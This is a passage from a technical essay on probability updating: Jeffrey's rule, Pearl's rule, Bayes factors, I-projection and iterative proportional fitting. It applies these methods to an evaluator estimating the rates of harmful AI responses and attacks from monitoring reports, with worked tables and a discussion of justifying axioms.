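If two reports concern the same partition, the later one replaces the earlier one. For example, if one monitor puts the probability of harm at 5% and another puts it at 8%, the evaluator ends up with whichever figure arrived last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests mixing conflicting reports and updating once on the mixture, though the evaluator would have to decide how much weight to give each monitor.

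Diaconis and Zabell also showed that the order of the updates makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged, as Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. The example fails this condition in both directions, since the harm report moves the probability of an attack from 0.200 to 0.212 and the attack report moves the probability of harm from 0.028 to 0.037. Safety evaluations will rarely meet the condition, because people make attacks in order to cause harm.

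Critics see this as a defect because the same two pieces of information ought to lead to the same belief in either order. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, answers that the information is not the same, because an experience that takes someone to 5% from one starting point differs from one that takes them to 5% from another. According to Wagner, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The new cell probabilities reflect all the evidence so far, so they cannot measure what the latest report contributed.

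The example shows the difference when the probabilities are written as *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. When the harm report comes first, it moves the odds of harm from 0.028/0.972 to 0.05/0.95, multiplying them by 1.83. When it comes second, the odds start at 0.037/0.963, and the multiplier is only 1.37. The evaluator has therefore treated the same report as stronger evidence when it came first.

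Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that the input should be the strength of the new evidence, expressed as such multipliers, called *Bayes factors*. In ordinary conditioning, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is true divided by its probability if the event is false. For the bell, this is 1/0.547, or 1.83. Wagner shows that if each report has the same Bayes factors in both orders, the final distributions agree. The converse also holds if the two partitions overlap enough.

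Taking both factors from the original prior, the harm report multiplies the odds of harm by 1.83 and the attack report multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.71. The results are:

| Method | P(harm) | P(attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, harm report first | 0.063 | 0.300 |
| Jeffrey's rule, attack report first | 0.050 | 0.307 |
| Bayes factors, either order | 0.066 | 0.315 |

It matters that these are ratios of odds. Jeffrey at first thought that ratios of new to old probability would work, but in one of his own examples the resulting "probabilities" add up to 441/437. Wagner recounts that Jeffrey saw the mistake and found that rescaling the numbers to add up to 1 would fix it, but never discussed this in print.

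Daniel Garber objected to Field in 1980 that repeating a single experience would drive a probability towards 1. An evaluator who read the monitoring report ten times and multiplied the odds by 1.83 each time would end up 92% sure that the next response will be harmful. Under Jeffrey's original rule, a second reading changes nothing. Garber's objection works against Field's interpretation, in which the input measures the direct effect of a stimulus on the person. It has less force against Wagner's version, where the factor represents what someone learns from new evidence, because the evaluator learns nothing from rereading the same report and should use a factor of 1.

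Weisberg's objection to the factors is harder to answer. If a scorer's flag always carries the same factor, it counts as much for someone who distrusts the scorer as for someone who trusts it. Letting the factor vary with background beliefs would solve this, but those beliefs may depend on what the evaluator learned earlier, in which case the order of updates can matter again.

For test results, the choice of input should depend on the evaluator's evidence. Bayes factors suit two fallible clues from independent sources, such as an informal warning about harm and a rumour about a wave of attacks, but not two reliable measurements of the same traffic. Someone who knows that harm is at 5% and attacks at 30% wants a distribution that matches both figures, and none of the three rows in the table does. An I-projection onto both constraints at once matches both, and there is no order of updates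 to choose.

### Jeffrey's update and Pearl's

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for uncertain evidence also takes the strength of the evidence as its input. It multiplies each cell's probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that cell were true, and then rescales. This is ordinary conditioning on an uncertain clue. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves that Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules agree when the evidence makes one cell certain. In other cases, their results can differ greatly.

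Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is then 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's. Jeffrey's rule takes 80% as the reader's final probability that the result is positive. Pearl's rule takes it to mean that what the reader saw favours a positive result by 4 to 1. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so combining the two raises the probability of a positive result to about 20%.

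*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) uses the label "all things considered" for the kind of report that Jeffrey's rule needs. A number without such a label is dangerous because the evaluator may apply the wrong rule to it. If the evaluator entered the monitoring result into Pearl's rule as likelihoods of 0.05 for harm and 0.95 for safety, the probability of harm would fall from 2.8% to 0.15%, even though the monitoring had found it to be higher than expected.

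The two rules also give different answers for a series of test results. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, give an example with a disease probability of 5% and a test that catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If two of three results are positive, applying Pearl's rule once for each result raises the disease probability to 64%, while Jeffrey's rule, with probabilities of 2/3 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative one, raises it to 33%. With 2,000 positives in 3,000 tests, Pearl's rule gives practically 100% and Jeffrey's still gives 33%.

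They attribute the gap to whether the tests are about an individual or a population. Three tests on one person are all evidence about that person, and Pearl's rule combines them. If the tests are on three different people, Jeffrey's rule averages what each result implies about the person who took it. Specialists do not always distinguish these cases. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, sent a similar problem to about a hundred academic colleagues and got seventeen replies. None used Jeffrey's update, and three respondents calculated the chance of the results as if each test were on a new person but then updated as if all the tests were on the same person.

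The same numbers could describe a scorer that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If it is run three times on one response, Pearl's rule applies as long as its mistakes are independent from run to run. That is doubtful for a language model rereading the same text. Running it once on each of many responses is closer to Jeffrey's case.

But with 2,000 of 3,000 responses flagged, Jeffrey's answer of 33% is not believable either. It assumes rigidity for the cells "flagged" and "not flagged", which keeps the chance that a flagged response is harmful at 49%, the same as when the harm rate was 5%. About half of the flags would then be false alarms, and the scorer would be flagging 51% of safe responses instead of 5%. If the harm rate has changed but the scorer has not, the scorer's error rates should stay fixed and the chance that a flag is correct should rise.

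Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study a procedure that does this. It applies Jeffrey's update, recalculates what a flag means from the new harm rate and the original error rates, and applies the update again. They give a short proof that no step can increase the relative entropy between the observed and predicted frequencies. Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, first proved this theorem using much more complex mathematics. Pinzón and Palamidessi instead show that each step is also a step of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method for finding the hidden rates that make the observed data most probable.

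In the example, the estimated harm rate goes from 5% to 33%, then to 61%, and eventually to about 73%, the harm rate at which this scorer would flag two thirds of responses. Because every step reuses the same 3,000 results, the original 5% eventually has no influence on the answer, and the procedure estimates the rate from the data alone instead of combining the data with a prior.

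## I-projection: the closest distribution that fits the results

Infinitely many distributions match both monitoring figures, 5% harmful responses and 30% attacks. The probability of "attack, harmful response" could be anything from 0 to 0.05, and choosing it determines the probabilities of the other three cases. The I-projection is the one of these distributions with the smallest relative entropy to the prior.

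### Measuring the departure

Relative entropy compares a new distribution Q with the prior P, case by case:

D(Q‖P) = the sum, over all cases, of Q(case) × ln(Q(case) / P(case)).

The ratio is the case's new probability divided by its old one. Its logarithm is positive if the probability rose, negative if it fell and zero if it stayed the same. The factor in front weights each logarithm by the case's new probability, so a case whose new probability is zero adds nothing to the sum.

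When Jeffrey's rule raised the probability of harm from 2.8% to 5%, it multiplied both harmful cases by 1.786 and both safe cases by 0.977. The logarithms of these are 0.5798 and −0.0229, so the relative entropy is

0.05 × 0.5798 + 0.95 × (−0.0229) = 0.0072.

Individual terms can be negative, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The other ways of reaching 5% harm described earlier are all further from the prior.

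| How harm reaches 5% | Relative entropy to the prior |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule on "harmful" and "safe" | 0.0072 |
| Attacks succeed 21% of the time | 0.0106 |
| 3.75% of ordinary requests end in harm | 0.0180 |
| Attacks make up 44% of traffic | 0.1523 |

These numbers measure the size of a change in belief, not how likely the change is to be right. A wave of attacks may well be the most common reason for a jump in harm, but that explanation scores worst here because it moves so much probability from one row of the table to the other.

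Csiszar stresses that relative entropy is also not a metric, or distance in the ordinary sense. One reason is that the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping P and Q in the calculation above gives 0.0060 instead of 0.0072.

### Deriving the solution

Suppose the report fixes the average of some score f at m. If p is a case's prior probability and q is its new one, the I-projection is the set of q's that minimises the sum of q × ln(q/p), subject to the q's adding up to 1 and the sum of q × f equalling m.

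The method of Lagrange multipliers, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, applies to this problem, adds a multiple of each requirement to the quantity being minimised:

sum of q ln(q/p) + λ × (sum of q − 1) − θ × (sum of q f − m).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q is zero:

ln(q/p) + 1 + λ − θ f = 0.

Solving for q gives p × e^(θf) times a constant that is the same in every case. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the constant is 1/Z, and

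q = p × e^(θf) / Z, where Z is the sum of p × e^(θf) over all cases.

The solution multiplies each prior probability by an exponential weight that depends only on the case's score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The curve x ln x bends upwards everywhere, so this solution is a minimum. With several constraints, each score has its own θ, and the exponent is the sum of the θf terms.

A larger θ shifts probability towards high scores, so the average always rises with θ and only one value can give m. For the 5% report, where f is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, θ is 0.603. This makes the weight e^θ equal to 1.83, the same as the Bayes factor in the earlier odds calculation. Dividing the weights 1.83 and 1 by Z = 1.023 gives 1.79 and 0.98, the same multipliers as in Jeffrey's rule.

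The formula also works in cases where Jeffrey's rule can't be applied. Suppose an evaluator sorts harmful responses into six grades of severity and has no idea which grades are common, so the prior is 1/6 for each, with a mean of 3.5. A trusted report then puts the mean grade at 4.5, but doesn't give the new probability for any grade or group of grades that Jeffrey's rule would need. The evaluator can still find the θ that produces a mean of 4.5 by trial and error. Setting θ = 0.3 gives a mean of 4.33 and θ = 0.4 gives 4.57, and a few more tries lead to θ ≈ 0.371.

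| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| I-projection | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each grade is now 1.45 times as probable as the one below it, and only grades 5 and 6 have become more probable. The report contained nothing about this constant ratio, which comes from the uniform prior and the exponential form. A different prior would have produced a different pattern with the same mean.

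### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule as special cases

It is no accident that the 5% report gave the same table as Jeffrey's rule. For any partition into cells E1 to En, with new probabilities e1 to en, relative entropy splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = sum of ei × ln(ei / P(Ei)) + sum of ei × D(Q within Ei ‖ P within Ei).

If the report fixes the cell probabilities, it also fixes the first sum. The second sum is zero when the proportions inside every cell stay the same, and positive otherwise, so the closest distribution is the one that satisfies rigidity. When one cell E gets probability 1, this becomes conditioning on E, and the relative entropy is −ln P(E). Learning for certain that the next message is an attack gives a relative entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, over 200 times that of the 5% report.

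In their tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics*, Csiszár and Shields (2004) prove an inequality that extends this result to the f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the chi-squared measure, the Hellinger distance and relative entropy with its arguments swapped. If every cell keeps some probability, minimising any of them gives Jeffrey's rule for a report about a single partition. An evaluator with one such report therefore doesn't need to decide which measure is right, but the measures can give different answers when there are reports on two partitions at once.

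### What the Pythagorean identity guarantees

Dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line creates a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem then relates the squared distances. Relative entropy has a counterpart. Let Q* be the I-projection of the prior P, and let T be any distribution that satisfies the same linear constraints. On a finite behaviour space,

D(T‖P) = D(T‖Q*) + D(Q*‖P).

The proof uses the exponential form. In every case, ln(Q*/P) equals θf − ln Z. Averaging this under T gives θm − ln Z, because T has the required mean m, and so does averaging it under Q*. The average under Q* is D(Q*‖P) by definition. The average under T is D(T‖P) − D(T‖Q*), since the logarithms of T cancel. (If the constraints force some cases to zero, the exponential form holds for the remaining ones, and the identity survives.)

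Suppose T is the true distribution. If the report is correct, the projection is closer to T than the prior was by D(Q*‖P), whichever of the permitted distributions T is. In the example, this improvement is 0.0072. If an evaluator's forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, using the projection instead of the prior raises the expected score by 0.0072 per interaction.

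The gain may be small compared with the error that remains. If a wave of attacks caused the extra harm, moving from the prior to the projection only reduces the distance to the truth from 0.1523 to 0.1451. If more successful attacks caused it, the distance falls from 0.0106 to 0.0033.

The updated distribution can be closer to the truth overall but further from it in some places. In that last case, the prior correctly put the harm rate on ordinary requests at 1%, and the update moves it to 1.8%. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary users would have been better off with the old figure.

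The guarantee also requires the report to be true. If the harm rate was really still 2.8% and nothing else had changed, the prior was already exactly right and any change to it makes things worse. But a report can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. The same calculation shows that, when the true harm rate is r, the improvement is 0.603 × r − 0.0229, which is positive for any r above 3.8%. Moving to 5% therefore helps a little if the true rate is 4%, but hurts if it is 3.5%.

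On infinite spaces, the identity can fail even when the projection exists, and Csiszar constructs an example with infinitely many linear constraints. This problem does not arise for a table of four cases.

### Fitting two results at once

The evaluator can now return to the two monitoring figures. Applying Jeffrey's rule first to one and then to the other spoiled the first figure each time. *Iterative proportional fitting* simply keeps going:

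1. Multiply the harmful column by 0.05 divided by its current total, and the safe column by 0.95 divided by its current total.
2. Multiply the attack row by 0.30 divided by its current total, and the ordinary row by 0.70 divided by its current total.
3. Repeat both steps until the totals stop changing.

| Step | P(attack and harm) | P(harm) | P(attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.0200 | 0.0280 | 0.2000 |
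| 1. Fit harm | 0.0357 | 0.0500 | 0.2116 |
| 2. Fit attacks | 0.0506 | 0.0633 | 0.3000 |
| 3. Fit harm | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | 0.2929 |
| 4. Fit attacks | 0.0410 | 0.0509 | 0.3000 |
| 5. Fit harm | 0.0403 | 0.0500 | 0.2995 |
| 6. Fit attacks | 0.0403 | 0.0501 | 0.3000 |

*Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (Brossard and Leuridan, 2016) traces the procedure to Kruithof in 1937, and statisticians have long used it to adjust survey tables to known totals. Each step is a Jeffrey update and therefore an I-projection onto one of the two constraints. Csiszar proved that on a finite space the sequence converges to the I-projection onto all the constraints together, as long as some distribution satisfies them and gives no probability to cases the prior excluded. He also pointed out a gap in an earlier proof by Ireland and Kullback.

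For a table this small there is a shortcut. The odds of harm are 0.10/0.90 for an attack and 0.01/0.99 for an ordinary request, so an attack makes the odds 11 times as high. This *odds ratio* also equals the product of the two diagonal cells divided by the product of the other two:

(0.020 × 0.792) / (0.180 × 0.008) = 11.

Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the odds ratio stays at 11 through every step. If x is the final probability of "attack, harmful response", the required totals make the other cells 0.30 − x, 0.05 − x and 0.65 + x, and

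x × (0.65 + x) = 11 × (0.30 − x) × (0.05 − x).

This simplifies to 10x² − 4.5x + 0.165 = 0. One root, 0.41, is impossible because it exceeds the total probability of harm, so x is the other root, 0.0403.

| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.0403 | 0.2597 | 0.300 |
| Ordinary request | 0.0097 | 0.6903 | 0.700 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

The estimated harm rate under attack is now 0.0403/0.30, or 13.4%, down from 16.9% when the evaluator knew only the 5% figure. It fell because the additional attacks account for some of the additional harm. At the old rates in each row, 30% attacks would have produced 3.7% harm. To account for the remaining 1.3 percentage points, the projection multiplies the odds of harm by 1.40 in both rows, which raises the rate on ordinary requests from 1% to 1.4%.

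Keeping the odds ratio at 11 is an assumption, much as rigidity was for a single report. Neither monitoring figure measures how strongly attacks and harm are associated, so the projection leaves that association unchanged. If the developer had just released a patch that works only against attacks, the evaluator would have good reason to expect a lower ratio and should add a constraint that reflects this or change the prior.

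The order problem from the previous section disappears if the evaluator keeps both constraints in force. The final table is the same whether the evaluator starts with attacks or with harm, and whether or not they had already updated the starting table on the 5% figure. Csiszár proves the general result that projecting onto some constraints, and then onto those constraints plus new ones, gives the same distribution as projecting the original prior onto all of them at once. Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* also focuses on revising two partitions together, and connects Jeffrey's rule to this kind of fitting.

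Csiszár's lemma also covers corrections. If the monitoring team later revises both totals, the evaluator gets the same answer by projecting either the original prior or the updated table onto the new figures. The withdrawn figures have no effect on the result, which is convenient if they were mistakes but also means that any evidence they contained is lost.

Rescaling rows and columns doesn't work for an average such as the mean severity grade. A related procedure, generalised iterative scaling, adjusts all the weights a little at each pass. In the severity example, it raises θ from 0 to 0.169, then to 0.260, and so on, gradually approaching 0.371.

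### Why the direction matters

I-projection minimises D(Q‖P) over Q, holding the prior P fixed. Minimising D(P‖Q) over Q instead gives a different rule. In the two-result example, this puts 0.0414 in the attack-and-harm cell rather than 0.0403, which raises the odds ratio from 11 to 12.9 and makes the harm rate under attack 13.8%.

A much larger difference appears when evidence rules something out. If the evaluator learns that the next message is certainly an attack, every acceptable new distribution gives ordinary requests a probability of zero. The reversed divergence is then infinite for all of them, because the prior gave ordinary requests a positive probability, so minimising it cannot single out one distribution. Minimising the forward divergence gives the conditional distribution. Anyone who wants a general rule that includes conditioning therefore has a strong reason to prefer the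 forward direction.

The reversed direction is the natural one for fitting a model to data. The maximum likelihood estimate, the model that makes the observations most probable, also minimises the relative entropy of the observed frequencies to the predicted ones. Pinzón and Palamidessi's theorem about Jeffrey's rule concerns this gap between observations and predictions. It is separate from the result that Jeffrey's rule is an I-projection, which concerns the gap between an old belief and a new one.

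The two directions are still connected. Suppose someone assumes that the true distribution is an exponentially weighted version of the prior, with unknown θ, and estimates θ from a sample by maximum likelihood. Csiszár shows that the resulting distribution is the I-projection of the prior onto the set of distributions with the sample's average, provided that average is not at an extreme that forces the probability of some cases to zero.

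### When no distribution fits

There is exactly one I-projection if the set of permitted distributions is closed and convex and contains at least one distribution at a finite relative entropy from the prior. *Convex* means that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. This guarantees uniqueness, because if two distributions tied for closest, an equal mixture of them would be closer still. *Closed* means that the set includes its boundary. The requirement "harm is above 5%" is not closed. If the prior puts harm at 5% or lower, 5.1% is closer to it than 5.2%, and 5.01% is closer again, so there is no closest permitted value. The requirement "harm is either 1% or 5%" is not convex, and for some priors the two values would tie.

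Linear constraints always define a closed convex set, but in practice the set may be empty or infinitely far from the prior. Suppose an evaluator's prior gives no probability to harm on ordinary requests, and two reports then give rates of 5% for harm and 3% for attacks. The reports are compatible with each other, but together they imply that at least 2% of requests are ordinary ones that cause harm. The prior gives such requests zero probability, so every distribution that fits both reports is infinitely far from it.

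In this situation, iterative proportional fitting ends up alternating between two tables, one with 5% for both harm and attacks and one with 3% for both, without giving an error message. Gietl and Reffel (2013), in *Accumulation points of the iterative proportional fitting procedure*, prove that when the procedure fits rows and columns in turn, it approaches at most two tables, one on the odd steps and one on the even steps. An evaluator who checked the table only after each even step would see the numbers settle and might not notice that the table violated half of the constraints.

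With three features the cycle can be longer. *A Note on the IPF Algorithm When the Marginal Problem Is Unsolvable* (Asci and Piccioni) studies tables with three yes-or-no features in which every pair of features has to match the same two-by-two table. When no joint distribution can do this, the procedure ends up cycling through three distributions. Such contradictions are easy to miss. For example, suppose three reports each compare a different pair of three automated scorers, and each finds that its pair disagrees on 80% of responses. Each report is possible alone, but with only two labels, at least one pair must agree on every response, so the average disagreement rate across the three pairs cannot exceed two thirds.

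Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, offer a variant whose fixed points minimise an information measure even when the constraints conflict. They do not prove that it converges, although successive versions of the table get ever closer to each other. Such a compromise is useful if the conflict comes from small measurement errors. But if two reports describe different traffic or define harm differently, a compromise table would hide a difference that the evaluator needs to know about.

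### Intervals

Small conflicts often disappear when the evaluator replaces exact values with ranges. An interval constraint still defines a closed convex set, so the existence and uniqueness results still hold. The solution keeps its exponential form, but θ is zero for any constraint that has no effect on the solution.

For intervals, the Pythagorean identity becomes an inequality, as Tulsiani shows:

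D(T‖P) ≥ D(T‖Q*) + D(Q*‖P).

The improvement is now at least D(Q*‖P). If the monitoring team reports only that the harm rate is between 4% and 6%, the evaluator moves the estimate to the nearest edge, 4%, which guarantees an improvement of 0.0023 as long as the range is correct. If the true rate is 5%, the improvement is 0.0060, compared with 0.0072 from moving to 5%, but the smaller move is less risky. If the true rate is 3.5%, outside the reported range, moving to 4% still improves the estimate slightly, whereas moving to 5% makes it worse.

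Checking each constraint separately against the prior can mislead, because satisfying one may also satisfy another. Suppose one report puts attacks at exactly 30% of traffic and another puts harm between 3% and 7%. The prior puts harm at 2.8%, which is outside that range, but applying Jeffrey's rule to the attack figure raises it to 3.7%, which is inside. That update is therefore the correct projection, and the harm report requires no further adjustment.

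Alternating between the constraints would give a different answer. Fitting the harm range first moves harm to 3%, and fitting attacks then moves it to 3.9%. Both constraints now hold, so the procedure stops, but the resulting table is further from the prior than necessary. Csiszar's convergence proof does not apply because it covers equations, not inequalities. Dykstra's algorithm corrects the error by undoing the previous adjustment for a constraint before fitting that constraint again. Here it would undo the early move to 3%, leaving harm at 3.7%, which is within its range.

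## What justifies a minimal-information update

By the Pythagorean identity, the I-projection is closer to the truth than the prior was if the report is correct, which gives the evaluator one reason to use it. But the identity measures closeness by relative entropy, so only someone who already accepts that measure, or the logarithmic score that goes with it, will find this reason persuasive. An evaluator who learns that the mean severity grade is 4.5 could minimise some other measure and get different probabilities for the six grades.

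### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980, Shore and Johnson tried to derive the method from requirements that mention neither information nor distance. They assumed that an update rule works by minimising some function of the prior and the new distribution, and asked that it satisfy four axioms:

1. *Uniqueness.* The rule gives one answer.
2. *Invariance.* The answer does not depend on how the evaluator labels the cases or, for continuous quantities, on the choice of coordinates.
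3. *System independence.* If the prior treats two systems as independent and each report concerns only one of them, updating them separately gives the same answer as updating them together.
4. *Subset independence.* If the evaluator knows the probability of each cell of a partition, and each further report concerns the proportions inside one cell, updating each cell separately gives the same answer as updating the whole table.

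Shore and Johnson (1980) argued that any update rule satisfying their four axioms gives the same results as minimising relative entropy. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy and ..."*, Johnson and Shore (1983) admitted that this does not follow for a finite list of cases. The proof needs a fifth axiom, which says that a prior that already fits the new information stays the same.

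The fifth axiom is needed to exclude a rule that ignores the prior and always picks the permitted distribution with the greatest entropy. On a finite list of cases, that rule satisfies the first four axioms. But an evaluator who used it after hearing that 2.8% of responses are harmful would raise the probability of an attack from 20% to 50%, even though the original table already implies the 2.8% figure.

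Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that such uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The main problem is the system independence axiom, which requires systems that are independent in the prior to stay independent when the evaluator receives separate information about each. Suppose an evaluator's prior gives two AI systems a 2.8% harm rate each and treats their failures on the same prompt as independent. Reports then put each rate at 5%. The I-projection gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% that both fail, as the axiom requires. Minimising the chi-squared measure gives 0.20%, so the axiom rules that measure out.

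The two reports are compatible with any joint failure rate from 0 to 5%. If a third report established that the failures are independent, every rule would have to give 0.25%, and it is hard to see why consistency should require more than that. Shore and Johnson's axiom also requires the update to preserve any independence in the prior when no report mentions joint failures. Uffink shows that without this extra requirement, a family of rules based on the Rényi entropies, including the chi-squared rule, satisfies the reasonable part of the axiom.

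*Generalized Maximum Entropy: When and Why You Need It* (2025) calls the extra demand "strong system independence" and notes that strongly correlated systems often violate it. Language models trained on similar data may well be vulnerable to the same attacks, in which case both could fail on nearly 5% of prompts, 20 times the projected figure. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) nonetheless defends relative entropy, partly because it gives independence the privileged role it has in science. This seems right as a default, since the chi-squared rule introduces a slight negative correlation between the two systems that no evidence supports. But the default depends on the prior's assumption that the systems are independent, and an evaluator who doubts that assumption should change the prior before updating.

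*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) argues that when people would normally minimise relative entropy, the rational response is usually a family of distributions rather than a single one. An evaluator who took this view would report a range of probabilities for each severity grade.

### Conditioning on the average of a sample

Another argument gets the I-projection from ordinary conditioning. Suppose the evaluator is certain that each harmful response is equally likely to have any of the six severity grades, independently of the others. A batch of responses turns out to have a mean grade of 4.5, and someone picks one response from it at random. In a batch of two, the grades must be 3 and 6 or 4 and 5, so each of those four grades has probability 0.25. Counting the combinations for larger batches gives:

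| Batch size | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The last row is the I-projection. This is an instance of the *conditional limit theorem*, also called the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves a version in which the distribution of one draw, given the constraint on the sample, converges to the I-projection in relative entropy as the sample grows. According to *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024), the whole sample behaves as if its members were drawn independently from the I-projection.

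A minimal-information update is justified because a sample of size n from the prior P has frequencies close to Q with probability roughly e^(−n × D(Q‖P)). As n grows, samples with the required mean therefore become more likely to have frequencies close to the I-projection, the distribution with that mean that minimises D(Q‖P), than to have any others.

The theorem applies only to a response drawn from the batch. The next response, outside the batch, is still equally likely to have any grade, because the evaluator was certain of those probabilities and treated the responses as independent. Grade 6 has a probability of about 0.347 for a response from a large batch and 0.167 for the next one. On these assumptions, a surprising benchmark score is due to chance in the sampling and gives no information about the system. An auditor could use the projection to estimate how many responses in a batch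 of 100 have grade 6 (about 35), but not to forecast the system's behaviour after release.

A mean of 4.5 or more would also be very unlikely by chance. If the six grades were equally likely, fewer than one in 500 million batches of 100 would reach it. Anyone who had even slightly doubted the prior would conclude that it was wrong.

An evaluator who has such doubts and wants to condition needs a higher-order probability, and the answer depends on that probability. Suppose someone learns only that 100 interactions with the usual mix of traffic produced 5 harmful responses. The evaluator who split their belief between failure rates of 4% and 28% under attack would raise the probability of the higher rate from 0.25 to 0.75 and put the probability of harm at 5.2%. This is close to the observed 5%, but they would attribute 85% of the harm to attacks, compared with 71% under the I-projection.

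*Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict* (Bickel, 2015) nevertheless uses the theorem to defend minimal-information updating. In Bickel's problem, someone learns from experts or from a diagnostic check that their prior should have been in a certain set. Bickel imagines a long series of draws from the old prior and conditions on their frequencies being in that set. Since the draws are imaginary, the series can be as long as necessary without new data, and in the limit the result is the I-projection. The proof requires a set with an interior, so a report of exactly 5% harm would have to be widened to a narrow band around 5%.

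This makes the update coherent, but it requires an odd higher-order probability. As the imaginary series gets longer, its frequencies become almost certain to match the old prior, so the probability of any report that contradicts the prior approaches zero. These probabilities don't describe an evaluator who thought all along that the harm rate might easily turn out to be 5%.

### Choosing a distribution afresh

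Jaynes may never have intended the method for updating. Gaifman and Vasudevan argue that, on a charitable reading, Jaynes used it to choose a distribution and then updated that distribution by conditioning. The choice is legitimate only if the constraints include "all the physical constraints actually operating in the random experiment". If later results contradict the predictions, the scientist concludes that the constraints left out some influence, discards the distribution and chooses another under different constraints.

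Jaynes's example of a die shows how much knowledge this requires. Hollowing out the spots removes a little weight from each face. Opposite faces add up to seven, so they differ by one spot (3 and 4), three (2 and 5) or five (1 and 6). Jaynes inferred that the differences in probability between opposite faces should be in the ratio 1:3:5, which means that the probabilities change linearly with the number of spots. This gives a physical reason to treat the mean number of spots as the quantity that matters. The exponential formula produces almost the same ratios when θ is small.

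Nobody has a comparable account of severity grades. Whoever wrote the scale chose the numbers, and if they had labelled the worst grade 10 instead of 6, a report of the mean would have imposed a different constraint. The projection is easier to justify for a model that a developer has trained to earn a high reward, with a penalty for relative entropy from the original model. By the same calculation that gave the I-projection, the ideal result of this training is the original distribution multiplied by a weight exponential in the reward. An evaluator who knew the average reward after training could use the projection with some confidence, although real training only approximates the ideal.

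Gaifman and Vasudevan concede that the meaning of a "complete" set of constraints is not entirely clear. Their reading protects Jaynes from several objections, but it offers little to an evaluator who wants to revise an existing table, because it requires starting again, which is not updating.

### The averaging objection

Shore and Johnson's axioms don't constrain how the updates for different possible reports fit together. Updates made by conditioning must satisfy the averaging property, but in 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that minimal-information updates can violate it.

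Gaifman and Vasudevan state the requirement in terms of *higher-order support*. An update rule has support if someone could assign probabilities to the possible reports so that every event's updated probabilities average to its original probability, with some chance that the report changes a probability. Reports about the harm rate meet this condition. Suppose the evaluator gives probability 0.45 to a report of 5% harm and 0.55 to a report of 1%. The probability of an attack would become 0.212 or 0.190, and the weighted average of these is the original 0.200.

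Reports about the mean severity grade fail it. If reports of 2.5 and 4.5 are equally likely, the expected posteriors are:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Expected posterior | 0.201 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.201 |

Changing the probabilities of the reports, or adding reports of other means, would not help. Friedman and Shimony proved this for quantities whose prior mean is one of their possible values. Shimony extended the result in 1973 to every quantity with at least three distinct values.

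For a case with score x, the projection multiplies the prior probability by e^(θx)/Z, where θ and Z depend on the report. The averaging property requires the expected multiplier, across all possible reports, to be exactly 1 for every score. Plotted against x, each multiplier bends upwards unless θ is zero, so their average also bends upwards unless the report is certain to change nothing. A curve that bends upwards can equal 1 for no more than two values of x. The averaging property can therefore hold when there are two scores, as for harmful and safe responses, but not when there are three or more, as on the evaluator's severity scale of 5, 1 and 0.

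An evaluator who thought the two reports equally likely and planned to use the projection would therefore give grade 6 a probability of 0.167 today but expect to give it 0.201 tomorrow. Learning the report cannot explain the difference, because 0.201 is already an average over both reports.

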